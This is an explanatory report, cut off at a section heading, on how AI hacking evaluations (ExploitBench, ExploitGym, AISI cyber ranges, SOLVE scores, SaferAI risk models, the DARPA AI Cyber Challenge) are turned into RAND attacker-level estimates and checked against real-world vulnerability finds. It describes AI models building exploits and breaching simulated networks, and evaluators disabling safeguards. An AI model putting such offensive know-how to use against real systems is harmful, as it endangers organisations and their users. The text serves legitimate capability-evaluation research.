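# Real-World AI Vulnerability Discovery as a Check on Evaluation-Based Estimates of Attacker Level

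## Attacker levels, vulnerabilities and AI hacking tests

AI models can find security flaws in software, and the stronger ones can also write code that exploits them. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test models on hacking tasks. They use the results to try to judge what level of attacker a model could match, or could help its user become, such as an amateur, a criminal gang or a state intelligence agency. This judgment is called an attacker-level estimate, and it affects decisions such as whether to release a model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the hacking skill of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was one of the main reasons the company held it back from general release.

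The estimates come from controlled evaluations, in which the evaluator prepares the tasks and knows in advance what will count as success. With software in ordinary use, nobody has set the right answers beforehand. It therefore makes sense to compare the estimates with external checks, which are events outside the tests that should differ depending on whether an estimate is right. This comparison requires knowing what hackers do, how people rank them, and what the tests measure.

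### From a flaw to an attack

Suppose a small company runs a website where people post photos. A program on its server makes a thumbnail of each photo and copies the caption into a slot in memory with room for 100 characters. The programmer forgot to make the program check the caption's length, so a longer caption overwrites whatever is stored next to the slot.

That is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid. In this case, a visitor can write to parts of the server's memory that should be off limits. The flaw is a zero-day until the program's makers learn about it and fix it. Once it becomes public, it usually gets a numbered entry, called a CVE, in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It stays dangerous on each server until the owner installs the fix.

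Now a visitor uploads a photo with a 5,000-character caption, and the thumbnail program crashes. The company has lost only one thumbnail so far. The photo is a proof of concept because it shows that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, but it doesn't show that the outsider can gain anything.

To do more than crash the program, the visitor has to control what spills over and where it lands, so that the program carries out the visitor's own instructions. A photo that does this is an exploit. It is much harder to make than a photo that only causes a crash, because a program can go wrong in countless ways and only a few are useful to an attacker. Defenders have also spent decades making this difficult. Modern operating systems shuffle the layout of memory each time a program starts, so an attacker can't rely on a location that worked before. Many programs also run inside a sandbox,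 a walled-off area that contains the damage. An attacker often has to complete several steps in order, such as learning where things are in memory and then gaining the ability to write there. The exploit also has to be reliable because, as Cheng and colleagues point out, an attacker may get only one try.

Even then the visitor only has the rights of the thumbnail program, which can open photos and little else. Gaining full control of the machine from there is called privilege escalation, and it often takes a second vulnerability. The customer records may be on a different machine, which the visitor must find and get into before copying the records and leaving, preferably without setting off an alarm. These steps together make up an operation, and the oversized caption was a small part of it.

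*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how quickly models drop out along this path. The test used 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with the browser engine's usual defenses on. Each model received the fix for each flaw, which reveals where the flaw is, and had three attempts of up to 300 turns, a turn being one round of reasoning plus one action. The table shows, for two of the models, the number of flaws out of 41 on which each model reached a given stage or a later one.

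| Stage | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the flawed code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 |
| Gained some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 |
| Reached beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 |
| Ran instructions of its own choosing | 18 | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 triggered nearly three quarters as many flaws as Mythos Preview, but it completed no exploits with Lee and Brumley's own scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. It completed one with OpenAI's scaffold. The successful runs also slowed down as they progressed. Mythos Preview typically gained its first foothold inside the engine within about 40 turns, but needed between 110 and 200 to finish.

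So skill at finding flaws is a poor guide to skill at exploiting them, and the two can differ even between one company's models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained far behind its Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The counts in the table date from the spring of 2026 and are already old. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated that model and its general-release counterpart, Fable 5.1, as the company's strongest yet on hacking tasks.

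### RAND's five levels of attacker

The attacker scale that matters most here comes from a report by RAND (2024), an American research organization, on how to prevent the theft of an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The protection needed depends on the attacker, so RAND worked with security experts to define five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, reprints the definitions unchanged.

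Each definition describes an imaginary team. An attacking operation belongs at that level if it is roughly as capable as the team, or less capable.

| Level | Comparable team | Time and budget | Infrastructure and access | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | None | Many hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking completely at random |
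| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure; no access to the target | Many individual professionals; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority attacks |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or one insider | Several months, up to $1 million; far less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has the access | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
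| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year, up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years, up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

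The levels in RAND's scale are cumulative, so an OC3 operation can do everything an OC2 operation can. They mark thresholds on a continuum, so an operation with 30 people and $3 million falls somewhere between OC3 and OC4. The levels' titles are only examples, and where a title conflicts with its definition, the definition takes precedence.

The scale ranks operations, not people. The same criminal group might run an OC2 operation one day, sending the same attack to thousands of strangers, and spend the rest of the year on an OC3 operation against one bank. Saying that a model makes its user "an OC3 attacker" is shorthand for saying that the user could now run an operation that would otherwise take roughly ten professionals several months.

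The scale also fits AI models somewhat awkwardly, because it combines skill, money, time and access into a single number and a model mainly supplies skill and time. OC1 and OC2 both describe one person, but the OC2 attacker is more skilled, works longer and has better tools. A model could plausibly make up most of that difference. OC4 adds legal cover, wiretaps and people who can walk into a building, which a model can't provide by writing code. RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a syndicate. A model can't give an outsider an employee's badge, so the relevant half of OC3 for AI is the ten professionals.

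When RAND had experts rate how feasible various techniques are at each attacker level, it told them to count a vulnerability only if it brought the attacker closer to the goal. A flaw that let an attacker run code on a random company device with no useful permissions did not count. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a real campaign typically chains several techniques, and their catalogue of techniques ranges from zero-days to bribery.

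### How evaluators test hacking skill

Most controlled evaluations of hacking fall into four kinds, and they line up fairly well with the path from flaw to operation.

The oldest type of AI hacking test is the capture-the-flag puzzle. The evaluator hides a secret string, the flag, inside deliberately vulnerable software, and the model has to break in to read it. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes Cybench, a set of 40 such puzzles from human competitions, where the first team to solve each puzzle took between two minutes and 25 hours. These puzzles are becoming less useful for distinguishing between strong models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level puzzles, when no model could solve any before April 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that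 near-maximum scores on older tests had hidden how far Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

In the second kind of test, the model reproduces a known vulnerability. It gets the source code of an old version of a program and a description of a flaw that the maintainers have since fixed. To succeed, it only has to produce a proof of concept, which is an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. CyberGym, which Yan also describes, has 1,507 of these tasks from 188 open-source projects.

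Exploit-building tests start where reproduction tests end. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which is larger than ExploitBench, uses 898 real flaws in everyday programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, models received an input that triggers it and had two hours to turn that input into a working exploit. With the standard defenses off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 120. When Wang and colleagues reran those successes with the defenses on, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21. A score on an exploit test therefore means little unless the reader knows which defenses were on.

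The test closest to a real operation is the cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to work its way from one machine to the next. AISI built one called The Last Ones, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10, and also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Governments now use such tests routinely. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relied on exploit building and The Last Ones in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed the Chinese model well below the leading models.

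Ranges are still easier to attack than real networks. In AISI's, the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, nobody is defending it, and tripping an alarm has no consequences. AISI limited its estimate accordingly, concluding that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had got it inside, but that it could not say for sure how the model would do against well-defended ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) make a bolder claim about attacker level in their title, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, but they too think that realistic tests now probably need live defenders, which makes the tests more expensive and the results depend on how good the defenders are.

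Test scores can also be too low if elicitation, the effort to get a model to show its full ability, is inadequate. The scaffold is a large part of elicitation. Yan reports that Claude Sonnet 4 captured important data in 3 of 40 simulated networks with one scaffold and in 37 with another. Evaluators must still convert scores into an attacker level. One method, described in Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, is to find the difficulty at which a model's success rate falls below a set threshold.

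### What should be visible outside the tests

An attacker-level estimate is a claim about the world. If tests indicate that a model raises its user to a given level, we can ask what real-world evidence we should expect to see and whether we see it.

Uplift, the thing to look for, is how much more a person or group can do with the model than without it. If a model raises amateurs to OC2, people with little training should be finding serious flaws that used to require a professional. If it raises a lone professional to OC3, some attacks by one or two people should start to resemble those of a gang. NCC Group, a security consultancy, expects AI's help to attackers to appear in incident records as greater speed and competence, but warns that it may be hard to detect at first.

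A lack of reported attacks is harder to interpret. The estimate might be too high, but it might also be that the model's safeguards work, that few criminals have access to the model yet, or that nobody has noticed the attacks. The last possibility matters most at the highest attacker levels. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

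The evidence comes from several kinds of sources. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defense research agency DARPA, automated systems searched for synthetic vulnerabilities, which the organizers had planted so that they could score the finds, and also found real ones. Bug bounties, programs that pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, publish rankings in which AI agents now compete with people. The valid-report rate, the share of reports that the recipient confirms as real, matters as much as the total number of reports. AI laboratories have used their own models to search for vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, and outside researchers, including some beginners, have searched for flaws with commercially available models. A few teams have tested AI agents and human professionals side by side on live systems. Recorded attacks are the most direct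 evidence of what an attacker can do, but victims and investigators seldom describe them in full.

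## How evaluation scores become attacker levels and what could test them

To turn a model's passes and failures on a few hundred hacking tasks into an attacker level, such as amateur, gang or spy, an evaluator has to judge how hard each task was, how often a model must succeed before it counts as able to do the task, and which real attacks become possible for someone with such a model. Results from outside the evaluation can show where those judgments were wrong.

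### Reading a level off a curve

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of leading models, has published a simple version of the procedure. The evaluator sorts the tasks by difficulty, runs the model on each task several times and plots the share of successful attempts at each difficulty. The curve usually starts near 100% on easy tasks, drops in the middle and ends near zero. The model's level is the difficulty at which the curve falls to a success rate the evaluator chose in advance, such as 10%. Irregular admits that a single number loses information, but thinks decision-makers often need one.

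Here are invented results for an imaginary model, on a difficulty scale that ends at 10. The right-hand column shows the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^10 if each attempt succeeds with probability p.

| Task difficulty | Success in one attempt | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 60% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 30% | 97% |
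| 7 | 12% | 72% |
| 8 | 4% | 34% |
| 9 | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |

With linear interpolation between the points, the one-attempt success rate falls to 10% at a difficulty of about 7.3, which is the model's level at that threshold. If the evaluator requires 50% success, the level drops to 5.3. With ten attempts, the levels are 9.5 at the 10% threshold and 7.6 at the 50% threshold. The same model can therefore be rated anywhere from 5.3 to 9.5, depending on the success threshold and number of attempts the evaluator chooses.

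These numbers matter because Irregular ties its difficulty scale, SOLVE, to human skill. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a newcomer to security research can solve tasks that score below 4, an experienced researcher those from 4 to 6.9, and an expert those from 7 to 8.9. Tasks from 9 up require top skills. The imaginary model's level is therefore that of an experienced researcher at 5.3, an expert at 7.3 and the best in the field at 9.5.

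The right threshold depends on the attack. Someone searching open-source code for flaws can try a thousand times, and each failure uses only a little computing time, so a low threshold makes sense. An attacker inside a bank's network may set off an alarm with the first mistake, so a model that succeeds one time in ten isn't much use. When AISI converts its scores into hours of expert work, it focuses on an 80% success rate, which would put the imaginary model at only 4.2.

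Repeated attempts also help less than the table implies if the model misunderstands a task in the same way every time. But a model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to do the task. If all 50 of an evaluator's attempts at difficulty 10 failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with ten attempts would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once.

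The method also needs tasks hard enough to make the curve fall, and evaluators are running out of them. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six of the institute's longest puzzle-type tasks every time. Each would take experts eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted a cap on how much text the model could process. If the curve never falls below the threshold, the evaluator can conclude only that the model's level is above the hardest task.

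### Scoring a whole operation

The original SOLVE scale covers only finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Irregular's newer version, SOLVE+, adds four other skills: reconnaissance, staying hidden, deceiving people, and planning. The evaluator splits an operation into steps and scores every step on each skill except planning. If c₁ to cₙ are the scores for the n skills, the difficulty of the step is

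ln(e^c₁ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1)).

The hardest skill mostly determines a step's score. A step that needs exploit writing at 3.0 and stealth at 1.9 scores 3.2, and one that needs both at 3.0 scores 3.7. The same formula combines the step scores into a score for the whole operation, and planning then adds at most two points.

Irregular tried this on a ten-step exercise modeled on the published methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hardest step, moving to a second machine with stolen credentials, scored 3.4. The whole operation scored 5.4, which is within reach of an experienced researcher.

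That score is surprisingly low for the work of a foreign intelligence agency, a typical OC4 attacker on RAND's scale. But SOLVE+ measures the skill the steps require, while OC4 also reflects staff, time and state help. The exercise also used methods that were already public, and inventing them may have been the hard part. A model that completed the exercise would show that it can repeat something a state once did, but that isn't enough to make it an OC4 attacker.

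### SaferAI's nine attack scenarios

Even a good measure of a model's skill has to be matched to an attack. Irregular gives the example of fully autonomous attacks on large corporate networks. A model that can only write deceptive emails doesn't pose this threat, but the risk changes dramatically if the model also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this matching. The project, led by SaferAI, modeled nine attack scenarios, each tied to one of RAND's levels. The scenarios range from phishing (sending fraudulent messages) at OC1 to espionage at OC5. At OC3, ransomware gangs attack small companies in one scenario and large ones in another. The OC4 scenarios involve sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

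In each scenario, the expected damage per year is a product of four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of each step, because the attack fails if any necessary step fails. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. They first used past incidents and expert review to estimate every factor for a world where AI gives attackers no useful help. To link these estimates to evaluations, an expert looks at a benchmark task, imagines that attackers have a model that can solve it and all easier tasks, and estimates the factor again. The tasks came from Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag puzzles, and from BountyBench, which uses 40 real vulnerabilities from bug bounty programs.

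This takes a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Those nine covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, which required 50 estimates from each person, with ranges and reasons. They worked in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the project used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the output for implausible values. A language model therefore generated most of the study's estimates of how much language models help criminals.

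In October 2025, the best models completed about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. With AI at that level, expected damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and phishing at OC1 rose the most. Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder attackers. The fall is also partly an artifact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the no-AI estimates. The narrower ranges excluded rare, very costly outcomes and so lowered the average. If models could solve every task in both benchmarks, estimated damage would be much higher still.

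AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. There was also no clear sign that ransomware gangs would move up from small companies to large ones, the kind of change an attacker-level estimate would lead us to expect. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The disagreement among the human experts supports that advice. They were fairly close on probabilities but far apart on quantities, such as how many attackers there would be, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same figure for every task, however hard. Experts whose estimates were further from the group's did not reliably give wider ranges, and the correlation between the two averaged only 0.38.

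Multiplying the factors turns small disagreements about each one into large disagreements about the total. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one expert thinks AI raises each of the four factors by 30% and another thinks it doubles each one. The first expects 2.9 times as much damage, and the second expects 16 times as much. The human and simulated experts disagreed in a similar way. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimates of the total increase were sometimes more than ten times as large.

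### RAND's feasibility scores

To tell whether a model has raised someone to a higher level, we also need to know what attackers at each level could do without it. The 2024 RAND report is a useful baseline. It lists 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights and scores the feasibility of each from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for attackers at every level from OC1 to OC5.

A score is a rough likelihood that a single operation at a given attacker level could carry out the technique against an average technology company with only widely available security. If the technique bypasses a particular defense, the company is assumed to have that defense. The technique must bring the attacker closer to the goal. The score also covers whether a suitable weakness exists, and whether the attacker can exploit it and would be willing to, given the cost and risk.

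A low score for one operation can still mean that a success somewhere is likely. If each of 50 independent operations has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. Also, because OC3 includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, its score describes whichever is better at the technique. For some techniques that is the employee, so a model that helps outsiders write exploits can't be compared with that score.

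RAND distinguishes "finding and exploiting individual zero-days" from "direct access to zero-days at scale". An attacker with one zero-day has one way in, while an attacker with a steady supply can choose among several and replace any that defenders patch. The experts RAND consulted disagreed notably about access at scale. In general, they agreed much more about the capabilities of OC1 to OC3 attackers than about those of OC4 and OC5, the strongest attackers, so the baseline is weakest at those two levels.

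If an amateur finds and exploits one zero-day with a model's help, that belongs in the row for individual zero-days. Hundreds of new flaws found cheaply would bear on the row for zero-days at scale only if they came with working exploits and stayed secret long enough to use. Researchers who report flaws to software makers give up that secrecy, but they show that someone else could build a secret supply.

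Many attacks don't need zero-days. RAND has separate rows for attacks on software whose owners haven't installed available fixes. In the follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, participants rated human intelligence threats, along with weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5.

### What evaluators claim in 2026

AISI's results are the most useful to compare with outside evidence because the institute has tested models from several companies on the same networks. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

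Anthropic had estimated that no other company would release a model with similar hacking skill for another six to 18 months. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that within weeks GPT-5.5 had completed the same network in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of capture-the-flag tasks. In a later round, AISI recorded 3 completions in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 6 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, since 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

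GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos were close only at some tasks, such as working through an undefended network. Lee and Brumley found with ExploitBench that they were far apart at exploiting a well-defended browser. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* summed up AISI's finding as a similar level of capability, but giving both models the same attacker level would hide their difference at browser exploitation.

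ExploitBench and CyberGym also support narrower claims than their names might suggest, because both start from a flaw that a human or a tool has already found. UK AISI and CAISI describe ExploitBench as a measure of how well a model develops complete exploits from a vulnerability it is given. It seems reasonable to expect a model that does well on these benchmarks to be good at finding unknown flaws too, but the scores don't establish that.

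AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) makes the newest and boldest claim. It describes a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones. The evaluators didn't deliberately plant a way in, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses, which makes the test more like an attack on a real network than earlier tests were. Both OpenAI models in the title solved the test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

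GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title are presumably the time of its fastest run, since Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The speed of progress caught AISI off guard, according to the AFP report in Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

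These results may not carry over to real companies. Zorz reports that the network had automated protection on its machines but no person or AI responding to alarms. It was small, had no real users or cloud services, and ran with one important Windows protection switched off. A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and it didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Attacker-level estimates are often claims about that help, so Zero Energy doesn't test them directly. Help from a person could also improve the results further.

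AI companies turn results like these into decisions by setting thresholds in advance. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework puts a model in the "High" category for hacking if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. The model could do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that are useful in practice. One way to reach the "Critical" category is to develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help. These thresholds refer to real systems, but much of the evidence comes from simulated ones, so outside results can show whether a company has put its model in the right category.

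The table pairs the main claims with results that would bear on them.

| Claim from tests | Outside result that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| A model can attack a small, weakly defended network once inside (The Last Ones) | Intrusions at small companies in which a model did most of the work |
| A model can get through a hardened network with no planted route (Zero Energy) | Trials on live networks with working defenses and people watching |
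| A model can build exploits for known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | Working exploits for current, fully defended browsers |
| A model can reproduce flaws from a description (CyberGym) | New flaws found in similar software without a description |

### What a find shows and what silence shows

How much a discovery outside the evaluation matters depends on how strong the evaluator's claim was. If the claim was that a model cannot find serious flaws in a modern operating system, one confirmed find refutes it, provided that the model found the flaw itself. If an expert picked the right file, suggested the type of flaw and threw out 40 false alarms, the find shows what the expert and the model can do together. That still matters for uplift, but it doesn't show what a beginner could do with the same model. The flaw also has to be new, since a model may have memorized an old one from its training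 data.

A single find gives much less evidence about whether the model finds such flaws reliably. To judge reliability, we need to know how many times people tried, how much they spent and how many of the reports were wrong.

A lack of finds is usually weak evidence because it can have many causes. Perhaps nobody looked, the people who looked used a poor scaffold, or the software makers are still fixing the flaws and haven't announced them. The evidence is stronger if capable people are known to have searched hard and recorded their failures.

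Finding a flaw is also only one step of an attack, and in the SaferAI models every necessary step must succeed. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker without AI has a 20% chance of finding a usable flaw and a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the other four. The overall chance of success is about 1.3%. An AI model that makes finding the flaw certain raises this fivefold, but only to about 6%. An attacker who was already good at the other steps would gain much more in absolute terms. When an AI model finds a flaw, this is therefore strong evidence about that step, but it is evidence about attacker level only to the extent that finding flaws was what held attackers back.

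### A worked example with missing failures

Selective publication makes all this harder, because people announce the vulnerabilities a model finds but rarely write up a week in which it found none. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

Imagine that a model is either strong, finding a serious flaw in 20% of software audits, or weak, finding one in 1% of them. Before seeing any evidence, we give the two possibilities equal odds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model is strong after some piece of evidence E is then

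P(E | strong) / (P(E | strong) + P(E | weak)).

If a team announces one audit in advance and finds a serious flaw, this is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. The table gives this result and four others.

| What we learn | Probability that the model is strong |
|---|---|
| One audit, announced in advance, finds a flaw | 95% |
| One audit, announced in advance, finds nothing | 45% |
| Ten audits, all announced in advance, find nothing | 11% |
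| 100 teams try, and we learn only that at least one found a flaw | 61% |
| 100 teams try, every success becomes public, and exactly one does | almost 0% |

One failed audit lowers the probability that a model is strong only from 50% to 45%, because even a strong model fails four times out of five. Ten recorded failures would lower it much further.

If 100 teams try, at least one is nearly certain to succeed with a strong model, but there is also a 63% chance that at least one succeeds with a weak model. A headline about a find that omits how many teams tried therefore raises the probability that the model is strong only from 50% to 61%. If we knew that 100 teams tried and exactly one succeeded, the same headline would be overwhelming evidence that the model is weak, since a strong model would have produced about 20 finds.

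This calculation is simplified, since real audits differ in difficulty and models have more than two possible levels of skill. Still, it shows why we can learn more from a competition in which every team faces the same software than from a longer list of impressive finds. It also shows why the valid-report rate is so useful, since that rate includes some of the failures that a list of finds leaves out.

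Records of attacks can be missing both failures and successes. Murray and colleagues note that attackers publish very little, and what they do reveal is usually about attacks that worked. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can only report attacks they noticed. If the recorded AI-assisted attacks are clumsy, attackers using AI may be clumsy, or investigators may have caught only the clumsy ones.

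### The objection that these tests miss real-world risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that evaluators have been measuring the wrong thing. A risk assessment normally identifies a danger and estimates how often it will occur and how bad it will be. A hacking test identifies a danger and gives some evidence of how often it will occur, because a model that fails at a task is unlikely to be much use for it. But a success rate doesn't measure whether the model saves attackers money, lets them attack more targets, is easy to use or helps them avoid detection, all of which also affect whether they adopt it.

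Their best example is phishing. The FBI's complaint center saw no notable rise in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and language models write fluent, personal emails at almost no cost. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly, which the group attributed to the shutdown of a service that gave away free domain names. If losing free domain names reduces phishing more than free email writing increases it, writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing.

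Lukošiūtė and Swanda also point to a decade of research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that an image-recognition system misreads them. One founding paper has more than 18,000 citations, but they found no documented case of an attacker using the central technique to cause harm in a working system.

Evaluators accept much of this. AISI calls evaluations an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact, and has responded in part by making its tests more realistic, as with Zero Energy. It has also tested models on a staging copy of its own computer systems, with the same detection and defenses as the real ones. Every model it used there found something worth fixing. Irregular has always treated capability as half of a risk assessment and the analysis of specific threats as the other half. Swanda coauthored the SaferAI study, which estimates the number of attackers and attempts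 as well as the chance of success.

But more realistic tests address only part of the objection. They can show that a model would get into a company's network, but not that criminals will use it. Criminals who can already buy stolen passwords or attack unpatched software may have little use for a zero-day, even a cheap one. In that case, models could find thousands of real vulnerabilities, as expected from the tests, and the number of attacks might hardly change.

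So the objection weakens forecasts of harm more than it weakens attacker-level estimates, which are claims about what someone could do with a model. Vulnerabilities found in real software can confirm such an estimate even if no criminal ever uses the model. To learn whether attackers are using models, we have to look at recorded attacks. The phishing figures are less reassuring than they seem because they end about a year after ChatGPT's release, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may have been slow to adopt it.

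## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, where planted and real flaws were found side by side

A system's score on planted flaws matters mainly as a guide to what it could do with real ones. Results on planted and real flaws are usually hard to compare because different people test different systems on different software. The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with the health research agency ARPA-H, removed most of those differences. In the final, seven automated systems searched modified copies of well-known open-source programs in which the organizers had hidden 63 synthetic vulnerabilities. The programs also contained real vulnerabilities that nobody had listed, and systems could score points for many of those too. Selection effects are a smaller problem because DARPA fixed the teams, software and budgets in advance.

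### The rules of the final

Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system over the next year. The scored round began in late June 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, the rules prohibited human interaction. Each system had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

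Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the contest in *SoK*, using the organizers' database and the finalists' code. Several of these researchers had competed, including members of the winning team. They count 48 scored challenges from 24 software projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. C programmers manage memory by hand, so mistakes like the photo website's unchecked caption are common. Java prevents most of those mistakes, and serious flaws in Java programs more often involve tricking the program into opening the wrong file or running a command. The organizers planted 40 flaws in C and 23 in Java, and left seven projects without planted flaws.

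In 16 of the challenges, called full scans, a system had 12 hours to search an entire program. The other 32 were delta scans, in which a system could see a recent change to the code and had six hours to find flaws introduced by that change. Real flaws earned points in full scans, but flaws in the older code earned nothing in delta scans.

To prove a flaw, a system had to submit a proof of concept, such as an input that made the program crash or hang. The system fed the input through a harness, a small program that passes data directly to one part of the software. A proof earned one or two points, and a correct patch earned three to six. A system could earn up to one more point for correctly judging whether a warning from another bug-finding tool was right. It could also gain or lose up to seven points for grouping the proofs, patches and warnings that belonged to the same flaw.

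A system could submit quite a few wrong guesses and lose little of its score. Zhang and colleagues report that the score fell by 6% for a system that was right half the time and by 13% for one that was right 40% of the time. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the share of correct submissions.

### How the winning system worked

The standard automated way to find crashes is fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. The fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and alters them further. Testing each input is fast and takes little compute, but the changes are random. If the harness takes a PDF file, for example, most changes produce a file that the program rejects at once.

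*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes how the winning system used language models to get around this. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, had a model read the harness and the source code and write scripts that generate inputs in the right format. The fuzzers started from those inputs. Other model-driven agents looked for suspicious code, worked out how the program reaches it, and tried to write an input that would trigger a flaw. Their failed attempts also went to the fuzzers, since an input that almost works may need only a few altered bytes.

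When an input caused a crash, ordinary software reran it to confirm the result and discarded duplicates by comparing where in the code the crashes happened. Patching agents then tried to fix the flaw, and the system rebuilt the program and tested the fix. Atlantis's incomplete logs record 1,003 proofs, of which 118 passed automatic verification. The official count was 43 distinct flaws.

Other teams divided the work between language models and fuzzing differently. Theori, which came third, gave language models as much of the work as it could. To find flaws, 42-b3yond-6ug relied on fuzzing and used models for little more than generating starting inputs.

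### 54 finds, reported as 77% and as 86%

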